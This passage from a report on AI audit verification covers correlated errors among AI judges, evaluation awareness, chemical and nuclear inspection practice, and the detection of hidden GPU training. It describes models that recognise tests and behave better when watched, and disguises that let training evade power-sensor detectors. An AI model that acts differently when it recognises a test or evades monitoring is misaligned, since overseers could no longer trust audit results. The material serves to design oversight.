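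That result is based on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen had to regrade all the answers after discovering that the first grading program misjudged wordy ones, a mistake that would have affected every team that used it.

Question format also affected how often every model failed. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, there were ten (12.7%) that no model answered correctly. With options, a model can sometimes guess correctly, so a large pool seldom fails completely. An auditor looking for a fault usually has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model would miss it. However, five AI judges graded the free answers,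 and they may have shared some errors too.

Using more models can still help. The best model failed on 16.4% of the maths problems, and about two-thirds of those were solved by at least one other model. But someone would have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In a separate pool of 15 models, Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to trust, and none achieved more than about a tenth of the possible gain.

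### From grading answers to auditing

These results transfer best to audits in which one model grades another's replies. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as right, compared with 67% for a model from another family. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and the other model 51%.

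If several teams use graders that resemble the audited model, they may all overrate it. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as correct. A team can estimate the size of this error by having people mark a sample of the same replies.

The evidence that AI tools share errors is weaker for test writing. Kohli cites work by Jiang and colleagues, which found that different models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. If three teams each asked a different model to write a thousand dangerous requests, they might therefore get much the same list, but these studies did not measure whether such lists would miss the same faults.

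Searching logs is even less like the tasks in these studies. A model that searches a log may have to notice a fault that nobody has described, and a deceptive auditee may have written the log to mislead it. The correlations of about 0.4 give auditors a reason to run their own measurements, but they are not estimates for this kind of work. An organiser could plant faults in a set of logs, give the logs to every team's model and compare which faults each model misses. Comparing the models only two at a time would not be enough, because Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models fail together.

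### Evaluation software that several teams use

Teams may also share the program that runs their tests. Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a model tasks and a closed environment to work in, then records and scores what it does. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, built its own framework in 2023 but has since moved to Inspect (METR, 2026), and its *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, decided to build all its new tests on Inspect after a three-month trial (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*).

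UK AISI reports that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect for their own evaluations. UK AISI also offers Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. According to a project page on Manifund, a funding platform, two staff members of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and six from UK AISI sent detailed feedback on the collection. UK AISI's list of Inspect extensions includes Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios, and Docent, Transluce's tool for searching records of what agents did. Being listed shows that a tool works with Inspect, but it doesn't show that the tool's maker relies on Inspect for audits.

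A fault in the framework could affect all these users. If Inspect stopped agents too early, every team might underestimate a dangerous ability. If it dropped part of a long record, every team would read the same incomplete record. Teams that use the ready-made tests could also inherit a wrong answer key. The maintainers of Inspect Evals say that the researchers who created these tests have too little incentive to do time-consuming quality checks.

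But each team using Inspect still chooses what to test and how to interpret the results. When METR updated its tasks, it changed the definitions of 40 and removed 15, generally because the instructions were confusing, an agent could easily cheat or the scoring was wrong. These faults were in METR's tasks, so another team could avoid them by using Inspect with its own tasks. A team that borrowed METR's tasks could inherit the faults even if it used different software. Using Inspect also could not cause several teams to trust a falsified payroll record or believe the same dishonest employee.

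A widely used open-source program also has advantages, because more people can find its bugs and one repair can help every team. Replacing it with several little-tested programs could add more errors than it removes. As a reasonable compromise, teams could share Inspect but repeat some important tests on other software, much as government institutes compared Inspect with Moonshot in their pilot. If the results differed, the teams could look for the cause before signing their reports.

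### Systems that recognise tests

Using different models and software does not help if the audited system changes its behaviour whenever anyone tests it. An AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in twelve models. Each model read records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and answered up to five questions about whether each record came from a test.

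Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real use, a model that could not tell them apart would rate the test as more test-like half the time. The least successful models ranked the pair correctly 76% of the time, and the most successful, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest.

These figures show what models can recognise when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but a model could also hide its ability by answering dishonestly. The examples of real use came from public collections, which may differ from a developer's own traffic. The choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, about as large as some of the differences between models.

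A model can recognise a test without acting on it, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often models act on it. They cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour in safety tests by altering the internal activity connected with this recognition. A model might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it believes its actions have no real consequences. It might also suspect a test without saying so. In one set of tests, models that did not reason in writing mentioned the possibility of a test less than 1% of the time, which does not show that they were unaware of it.

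Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 5% of ordinary requests of a certain kind, but always refuses when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, a team that sends 1,000 requests will see about five failures and report a failure rate of 0.5%. Three separate teams would probably report similar figures, all about ten times too low. They would still find the fault, because the model fails to recognise some tests, but they might miss a rarer one.

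Tests written by separate groups can still be recognisable. The study covered 13 benchmarks, including tests of coding, science and cybersecurity. For some of them, three recent models classified the records as tests more than 83% of the time on average. However, in a smaller comparison, six models also classified real uses as tests about half the time. A system that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might therefore behave well in some of its ordinary work, which would make the difference smaller than in the example.

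### How teams can reduce these errors

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites one in which combining different models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Mixing models is therefore worthwhile, but teams should choose them by comparing their errors on realistic audit work, and repeat the comparison whenever a company updates a model.

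Deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, can add evidence that a panel of models lacks, such as the result of running a piece of code instead of asking several models whether it works. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, on the blog elmerdata, summarises a paper in which Yang Shu added such evidence to a panel of AI judges. Accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 percentage points on cases where the judges were split, but did not change elsewhere. Because a single extra vote could not overturn a unanimous verdict, a failed check should be enough to reopen one.

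Fixed rules can also be wrong, like the one that counted every "sorry" as a refusal, so two teams should write their rules separately. They should use them only for claims that a rule can settle, such as how many chips are in use, and not for whether a company's reasons for releasing a model are adequate.

Human re-performance, in which a person repeats a check from the original evidence, may provide more independent judgements. In Kohli's study, simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three datasets. The comparison favours people because Kohli defined the majority human view as the right answer. People also miss the same difficult faults as each other, as Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did.

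Human checks are expensive, so teams would have to sample. Suppose a model has marked two million log entries as harmless, and people read a random 500 of them without finding a violation. The team can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the entries contain one, but that could still be almost 12,000 entries. Random human checks can reveal that a model often misses violations, but they are unlikely to find a single hidden act.

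Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with different training, and suggests treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar cases as a possible warning. This combination makes sense for reading logs and grading replies, but it does not address a system that recognises that it is being tested.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by making them more like ordinary use. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and asks the model under test to write a new one. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carried traces of the original model, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Real conversations also seldom include the circumstances that worry auditors most, and if the developer gives every team the same collection of conversations, the teams share another source of evidence.

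Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its result, and their software works with any test built for Inspect. Several teams could then avoid relying on tests that are all equally easy to recognise. Teams with access to a model's internal activity could also look there for signs that it recognises a test, so they would not depend on the model to answer honestly. Auditors could also compare the system's behaviour in tests with records of what it did for real customers, if they could check that the developer had not altered the records or chosen which ones to share.

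## Existing inspectorates: separate laboratories and unannounced visits

Inspectors of chemical and nuclear sites have long had to judge evidence from the party they are checking. They send samples to separate laboratories and sometimes arrive with little or no warning, and both practices resemble the proposals for AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

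### One sample, two laboratories

When OPCW inspectors bring a sample back from a site, staff at the organisation's laboratory in the Netherlands give it a new code and send it to two outside laboratories, which analyse it and report back. In the procedure described in Atas's conference slides, a control and a blank accompany the sample.

These precautions guard against different problems. The new code hides the sample's origin, so a laboratory owned by one government cannot easily favour an ally or incriminate a rival. The blank is similar material without the suspected chemical. If a laboratory finds nerve agent in the blank, it has probably introduced the contamination itself. The control has known contents, so a laboratory that misreads it may well have misread the real sample too. The blank and control are most useful if the laboratory cannot tell them apart from the real sample.

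The OPCW selects the laboratories and, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, does not disclose which ones worked on a particular case. This makes it harder for an accused state to pressure them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the chosen pair for shared dependencies. Five countries have two approved laboratories each, and an outsider could not tell whether both parts of a sample had gone to the same government.

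The same page has no rule for cases where the two laboratories disagree. The blank and control would help, because a laboratory that got those wrong deserves less trust. If both laboratories got them right, the chemical might be unevenly distributed in the sample or close to the instruments' detection limit. Another laboratory would then have to analyse more of the material.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within a facility's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of these and what inspectors observed. If nobody can explain the discrepancy, the agency may conclude that nuclear material is missing. AI auditors could adopt a similar rule before they begin, requiring the developer to explain any conflict between two teams' results and preventing the lead auditor from simply choosing the more convenient result.

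### How laboratories qualify

The OPCW sends real samples only to laboratories that hold a recognised accreditation and keep passing its proficiency tests. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a test in which laboratories had 15 days to identify any suspected chemical weapons compounds in six samples. A laboratory stops receiving real samples unless it has taken at least three of the last five tests and its three most recent grades are three As, or two As and a B.

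These tests do exclude laboratories. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under temporary suspension. Of the 22 listed laboratories that took the 56th test, in 2024, seven scored below A. Only three of those 22 had scored below A in their previous tests. The 56th test may have been harder, or the difference may be due to chance. The grades can't be used to tell which, because they don't show which chemicals each laboratory missed.

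A regulator could give AI audit teams a similar timed test every year, with seeded faults in place of chemicals, and stop using any team that failed.

### What the laboratories still share

The IAEA collects dust by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, and its analysts can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. Staff remove the country and place from each sample's label before sending it to an outside laboratory. The IAEA explains that they also mix quality-control samples in with the real ones to measure each laboratory's accuracy without its knowledge.

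In 2021 the agency collected more than 470 of these samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of them, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. These figures don't measure how often two laboratories analyse the same cloth. By contrast, *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that a single IAEA laboratory in Austria analysed nearly all samples of nuclear material itself.

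The outside laboratories also share some dependencies. The Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States is one of 26 in the network, seven of which belong to the US government (SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories*). Savannah River has IAEA approval both to analyse nuclear material and to provide reference materials, which laboratories use to check their instruments. An error in a reference material could affect every laboratory that used it. Chemical laboratories exchange methods through the OPCW's network, and a twinning programme lets paired laboratories exchange staff. These exchanges probably improve the weaker laboratories, but may also spread the stronger ones' mistakes to them.

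The largest dependency between the two laboratories arises during sampling, because the same inspectors collect the material for both. Suppose the inspectors fail to sample the contaminated spot in 10% of cases, and each laboratory independently misses the chemical in 2% of the samples that contain it. With one laboratory, the process misses 11.8% of violations, and adding a second reduces this only to 10.0%. If a second group of inspectors took its own samples and sent them to a different laboratory, the figure would fall to about 1.4%, provided the two groups made unrelated mistakes.

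### What surprise adds

Separate laboratories cannot find a violation that the auditee suspends whenever inspectors are due. Suppose a company runs a forbidden job in 10% of periods and stops before any visit it knows about. Announced visits will never coincide with the job. One visit at a random time has a 10% chance of doing so, and twelve such visits coincide with the job at least once with probability

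1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

It would take 22 visits for the chance of at least one coinciding with the job to pass 90%. If the job ran in only 1% of periods, twelve visits would have an 11% chance of coinciding with it, and reaching 90% would take about 230. Random visits are therefore much better at catching long or repeated violations than at catching a single brief act, such as copying a model's weights.

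The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise the violation when they are present. If the team cannot recognise half the kinds of violation, its chance of detection is 36% with twelve visits and cannot exceed 50% with any number of visits. The table compares ways of using twelve visits, assuming every kind of violation is equally likely.

| Who makes the twelve visits | Chance of detection | Limit with unlimited visits |
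|---|---|---|
| Any team, with enough warning for the company to stop | 0% | 0% |
| One team that can see every kind of violation | 72% | 100% |
| One team that can see half the kinds | 36% | 50% |
| Two teams that can see the same half, with six visits each | 36% | 50% |
| Two teams that can each see half, with unrelated blind spots and six visits each | 41% | 75% |
| Two teams that can each see what the other cannot, with six visits each | 47% | 100% |

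With only twelve visits, replacing one team with two complementary teams raises the chance from 36% to 47%. The benefit grows with more visits, because two teams can keep improving the result after a single half-blind team has approached its limit.

The timing has to remain unpredictable after each visit. If an inspectorate always visits once a month, on a random day, a company visited on the 3rd knows that no inspector will return before the 1st of the next month. To prevent this, there needs to be some chance that inspectors will return the next day.

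Short notice of an inspection is useful only if it is shorter than the time needed to hide a violation. A factory might need weeks to remove a production line, but a data centre can stop a computing job almost at once. Even an hour's notice may therefore be too much unless the inspectors have a record of what was running before they arrived.

### The record of arms inspections

In the main nuclear arms control agreements, inspectors have done better at known sites than at finding secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and many states accepted agreements that make it easier for the IAEA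 to investigate suspicious sites.

Baker found no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems. This is encouraging, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and any undiscovered violation would not appear in the record.

The available record contains little evidence about the separate effect of surprise. The IAEA makes some inspections at short notice or unannounced, but its published total for 2024, more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, combines these with all its other visits. To measure the effect of surprise, researchers would need to know how much notice each site received and what inspectors found there.

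The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, in which one member state can ask the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site in another at short notice. No state is known to have asked for one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states have not invoked challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. A request is in effect a public accusation, which may harm the accuser more than it helps. They propose that, under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

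Their observation comes from a research event in April 2026, where teams spent two days analysing arms control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The data cover 99 ways of checking compliance in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other, while an international body does the inspecting in 47% of cases in agreements among many states.

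In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed the same data and found that international bodies run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator. By their counts, about 43% of the mechanisms run by international bodies allow a challenge, compared with 5% of those in which states inspect each other. The two teams disagree about whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 or 33 treaties, but this hardly affects the pattern.

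These figures describe treaty rights. They don't show how often inspectors used those rights or whether they found anything. An international body may be harder to accuse of bias than a rival state, but if all its members rely on its inspectors, they all depend on the same judgement and tools. When two states inspect each other, each has its own team, but only one team checks each state. Neither model provides several separately chosen teams at the same site.

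Some inspectors avoided the problem of timing visits by staying on site. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits to investigate anything unusual. Continuous monitoring leaves the auditee no unobserved period, but it requires instruments that the auditee cannot fool.

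### The Danish hospital trial

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that directly compared the two kinds of visit. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark and randomly assigned the 23 that agreed to take part, 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones.

The researchers told every hospital the date of a meeting with its managers and let it assume that inspectors would come two days earlier. At the 12 hospitals in the unannounced group, the inspectors came about three months before that. Nine trained inspectors worked in pairs of a nurse and a doctor, and checked up to 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety in each department they visited.

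The inspectors found full compliance in 96.0% of measurements at the hospitals they visited unannounced and 96.5% at the others. Compliance was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower for unannounced visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on six standards critical to patient safety.

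The trial gives fairly good evidence against the researchers' expectation that unannounced visits would find twice the rate of non-compliance, 10% instead of 5%. It doesn't exclude a smaller effect that would still matter. At the hospitals told in advance, about 3.5% of measurements were non-compliant, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean roughly 70% more non-compliance.

The trial was also less precise than planned, because results from the same hospital were more alike than expected. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.01 between such results and found 0.11. The earlier formula for the effective number of auditors also applies to measurements. With an average of 704 measurements per hospital, the 16,202 measurements were equivalent to only about 200 independent ones. At the assumed correlation, they would have been equivalent to about 2,000.

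A more serious limitation in applying the Danish result to AI is that the hospitals had little to gain by hiding anything. The researchers had agreed to keep the results private and out of accreditation decisions, so managers who expected a visit had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have prepared, though they could not confirm this. The result is therefore better evidence about finding honest lapses than about catching deliberate concealment. In Gujarat, by contrast, unannounced re-checks affected the auditors' pay, but they were part of a larger reform.

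Australia has since required short-notice assessments, for example with 48 hours' warning, at all its public and private hospitals. In *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) list some ways hospitals can manipulate scheduled assessments, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty and distracting assessors from problem areas. They consider the evidence for short-notice visits limited. An Australian pilot cited by Ehlers and colleagues suggested that more organisations would fail with less warning, but studies of the American hospital accreditor that switched to unannounced visits in 2006 were inconclusive.

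### Surprise visits to data centres

An unannounced visit to a data centre would be most useful for checking physical arrangements that an operator could change and then restore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one such arrangement, a limit on how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. They could still send text replies to users but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a large model.

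An inspector who arrived unannounced could find an unauthorised fast cable without reading any code or model weights. Inspectors could count chips in the same way, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they install cameras to detect any that leave the building.

Visits reveal little about what the chips are computing, so one proposal is to put a secure processor beside each chip to save copies of the chip's memory. If it saved them at moments the operator could not predict, inspectors could compare what the chip was doing with what the operator had declared. This would take the operator by surprise without a visit, but all the teams that used the processors would depend on their security.

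Random visits also need a list of places to visit. The same study recommends tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain instead of relying on a search for hidden data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together. The IAEA already makes a comparable check on nuclear material. Every quarter, it sends states a list of foreign shipments and receipts that it cannot match to a report from the other side. Inspectors could similarly compare a chip maker's sales with the chips they count at data centres. A buyer could then no longer hide chips just by leaving them off its own list, though it could still collude with the seller.

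Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers such hardware lists sound in principle but hard to introduce soon, because a central body would need the power to demand them. In the meantime, Krawec suggests that researchers build a public database of company announcements, news reports, patents and shipping information. The database would inevitably be incomplete, but it would give auditors some evidence that does not pass through the auditee.

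### Random checks after the operator has committed

Inspectors can also surprise an operator by choosing which computing records to examine. This works only if the operator locks in the records before learning which ones the inspectors chose. It can do so with cryptographic hashes, short mathematical summaries that can also protect logs from later changes. A hash does not by itself reveal the contents of a large and unpredictable file.

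A check of a data centre could then take four steps:

1. The operator keeps a record of each chip's work in each hour, including the code, the data and the result.
2. At the end of the day, it sends the verifier a fingerprint of every record but keeps the records themselves.
3. The verifier chooses some of the records at random.
4. The operator produces those records, and the verifier checks them against the fingerprints and repeats the work to see whether it gives the same result.

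The second step must come before the third. If the operator knew which records would be chosen before it sent the fingerprints, it could make those few look honest and leave the rest false or blank. Once it has sent the fingerprints, it cannot change a record without detection, and any false record may be chosen.

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier can recognise a false one, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the data centre has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. If only one record in a thousand is false, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. The method therefore suits large training runs, which occupy many chips for a long time. If there is a single false record among a million, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding it.

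The fingerprints cannot show that the operator recorded everything. To check that, the verifier has to compare the recorded chip-hours with the total the chips could supply. Ten thousand chips can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in 30 days. If the records cover only 6.9 million, the operator has to explain the other 300,000, enough to run all the chips for 30 hours. An unannounced count of the chips supports this calculation, because the operator could otherwise make the totals agree by declaring fewer.

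Repeating the work shows that the recorded code and data give the recorded result, but not that a particular chip did the work in a particular hour. An operator could record an old job a second time, with trivial changes that alter its fingerprint, and use the chip for something else. Power readings or copies of the chip's memory would make this harder.

Several audit teams could each choose records at random and repeat the work with their own software. They would still all rely on the system that made the records, just as two chemical laboratories rely on the same inspectors to take the sample. The organiser could also follow the laboratories in removing the developer's name from the records and mixing in some that it knows to be honest or false. Hiding the developer's identity would be difficult because the code and training data may reveal it.

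### Secrecy, spying and delay

Governments may object that inspections would reveal where their data centres are. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This reply is strong on locations but weaker on what happens inside the data centres, because a visitor could copy a model's weights, whereas an inspector who looks at a missile cannot take home a working copy.

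Operators may therefore fear that inspectors will spy or plant malicious software. Baker thinks researchers could reduce this risk to a level that states accepted for nuclear sites, but only if they first develop ways to check chips without exposing private data. Unannounced visits make the problem harder because the operator has no time to move sensitive material out of sight. The two sides could agree in advance which rooms inspectors may enter and which instruments they may carry, and leave only the time of the visit unannounced.

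Random selection of records can also limit spying. If a verifier could choose freely, it might ask for the records that contained the most valuable secrets. To prevent this, each side could pick a secret number and give the other a fingerprint of it. Both sides would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the records. The selection is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random, so neither side can control it alone. The verifier would still see the selected records unless secure equipment repeated the work and reported only whether the results matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data centre that both sides trust for this purpose, but describes it as hard to achieve.

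An auditee can also defeat a surprise visit by delaying it. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Iran had tried to clean up the sites, which the IAEA said had impeded its work, but the inspectors still found particles because uranium dust is hard to remove completely. Data in a chip's memory may disappear as soon as the chip loses power, so a short delay could do more damage to an AI inspection than a long one did in Iran.

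Sending fingerprints of the records every day would partly address this problem, because the operator would be committed to their contents before any dispute over access began. It could still refuse to produce the records, but verifiers could count the refusal against it. The IAEA lists denial or restriction of access as an example of a possible anomaly.

But a finding of that kind does not give inspectors access. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had been able to visit almost all the undamaged facilities, with advance notice, but none of the damaged ones. The Daily Herald reported that, as of June 2026, inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant, since the agency's February report. A regulator could require a company to grant immediate access as a condition of continuing to operate, and an insurer could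 require it as a condition of cover.

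## Adversarial testing of verification mechanisms

Sensors, logs and fingerprints of records help inspectors only if the auditee cannot fool them. The most direct way to find out is to let someone try before an agreement depends on the answer. Suppose an operator has promised to use certain chips only for inference (running finished models to answer requests) and never for training. A tester would start a training job on those chips and check whether the power sensor raises an alarm. This is different from red-teaming the model, which means sending it requests to see whether it will give dangerous help, and the model could pass its test while the sensor fails, or the reverse.

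Testers can probe procedures and people in the same way. They can delete an event from a log and see whether the auditors notice the gap, run an evaluation on a model with a known defect, or give an audit team a case with a planted violation, as in the hidden-objective experiment.

### From the claim to the retest

A test programme begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification equipment, gives the example "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period" in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It uses such claims to decide which instruments to install and what the testers should try to break. A claim is easier to test if it also sets a minimum size for a violation. Without one, a tester could defeat the claim with one second of training on one chip, which would not show whether the instruments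 can find a training run large enough to matter.

The testers need written permission from the owner of the data centre, which must specify which machines and whose data are off limits and name someone who can stop the test. They also need as much access as a real cheater would have. A state could build a replica of the verification equipment and, as Cankaya warns, rehearse an attack in secret until it worked reliably. Testers who have two weeks with a sealed box are much weaker than that opponent, so they should also get the design documents and a copy of the equipment to practise on.

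Next they prepare the seeded faults. For the inference claim, these would be training jobs of different lengths and disguises, mixed with periods of honest work. They use the honest periods to measure false alarms, which can also ruin a verification scheme. If alarms often turn out to be malfunctions, a state caught cheating can blame a malfunction too. If the other side treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants tests to identify the usual causes of false alarms before deployment, and both sides to agree in advance how they will investigate one.

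Tests of an audit team should be blinded. The team should not know how many faults the testers have planted or when they will appear, and whoever marks the team's report should not know who wrote it. Blinding also matters when testing a sensor, because its builders could tune it to a test they expected. Lucid therefore does not review its testers' plan in advance. When the planted fault is an AI model's behaviour, evaluation awareness can also spoil the result.

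The report should list every attempt, including the ones that failed. It should also distinguish faults the sensor missed from faults that set off an alarm the staff dismissed, because the first call for better equipment and the second for better procedures. After the builders make repairs, the testers repeat the old attempts to see whether the repairs worked, and add new ones to see whether they also work against attempts the builders have not just seen.

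### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the testers plant 30 representative faults and the auditors find all of them. The auditors may be perfect, or they may have a modest miss rate and have been lucky. If they miss a share m of such faults, and the attempts are independent, they will find all 30 with probability (1 − m)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

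Auditors who find all 30 faults could therefore still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten. They would have to find 59 out of 59 to bring the upper bound on that rate below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to bring it below 1%. If they miss one of the 30, the bound rises to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that each fault is a separate trial. Suppose the 30 faults are ten versions of each of three tricks, and the auditors either find every version of a trick or none. The testers have then run only three separate trials, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of 63%. Thirty faults from one inventive person may be closer to this case than to 30 separate trials.

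A deceptive auditee will not pick its faults at random, so the testers should also report a separate result for each kind of fault. However, each bound will then be looser because it is based on fewer faults.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Testers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of, but when two teams search separately for real ones, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and later checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

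Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all faults. If its 20 faults are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30. In general,

estimated total = (first team's faults × second team's faults) / faults in common

Here the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 faults. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. Even when the teams work independently, chance gives the estimate a standard error of three or four faults.

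The method underestimates the number of faults if the teams tend to find the same ones. Suppose there are really 60. One team finds a third of them and the other a quarter, so the lists still contain 20 and 15. Independent teams would have about five faults in common, and the formula would correctly give 60. But if the teams' findings correlate at about 0.41, close to what the earlier studies measured between AI models, they will have about 10 in common. The formula then gives 30 again, so the organiser expects five undiscovered faults when there are 35.

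In the extreme case of the sabotaged project, four auditors fully identified one of three serious faults, and an estimate from any two of them would have put the total at one. Teams with complementary methods have few findings in common, so the formula overestimates the total. For a safety decision, an overestimate is usually less harmful than an underestimate.

An organiser can plant faults in a system to test how far to trust the estimated number of faults. If two teams search a system with 60 planted faults, the organiser can compare the formula's estimate with 60 and learn how strongly the teams' findings overlap. The resulting correction will apply to real faults only if the planted ones resemble them.

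### Can a power sensor recognise hidden training?

Three studies published in 2026 tested whether a verifier could tell from physical readings that a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI, was training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters built into the chips, which report power, temperature and similar quantities once a second. An operator could falsify these counters unless the hardware prevented it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead took readings from a probe clamped around a power cable, which bypassed the operator's software.

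Both used examples to teach a detector to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave the detector only examples of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

| Study | Equipment and data | Headline result | Disguises the detector had not learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on nine types of GPU; 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | 92.2% correct on average; 43–87% on the hardest |
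| Gargiulo and Kulp | External probe on one GPU; 1,610 recordings, 680 of them disguised training | 97% classified correctly without disguises | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth |
| Kimpson | External probe on one GPU; 23.4 hours of recordings | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second periods; all 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test |

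The averages are high, but in the first two studies the weakest results matter most against a deceptive operator. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a detector that misses a violation can still be useful if it forces the violator to use many more chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp also give a short example of repairing a detector and retesting it. One disguise often succeeded, so they added a rule to detect a brief dip in power that the disguise had not removed. They set the rule so that it did not reclassify any of their honest recordings as training. Detection of that disguise then rose to at least 98%. But the retest used the same disguise that had prompted the repair, so it does not show how well the detector would work against an operator who knew about the new rule. Rahman and Tajdari went further, improving the disguises and the detector in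 turn over five rounds.

Kimpson's 188 detections would give an upper bound of about 1.6% on the miss rate if the episodes were independent and representative. However, they all hid training in the same way, on the same chip and on the same day. Forty-seven of them began while an alarm was already active. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor was flagging little of the work between episodes. Excluding them would raise the bound to about 2.1%, and it would still apply only to this method of hiding training.

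The false-alarm result is uncertain because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran real inference for only about 29 minutes. No alarms in 29 minutes is compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every eight hours would mean about 1,250 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips, far more than inspectors could investigate.

### Loud and silent failures

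In the experiment most useful to test designers, Kimpson deliberately set up the monitor wrongly. The monitor used one set of recordings of permitted work to learn what such work looks like and another to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because any operator or inspector would notice it.

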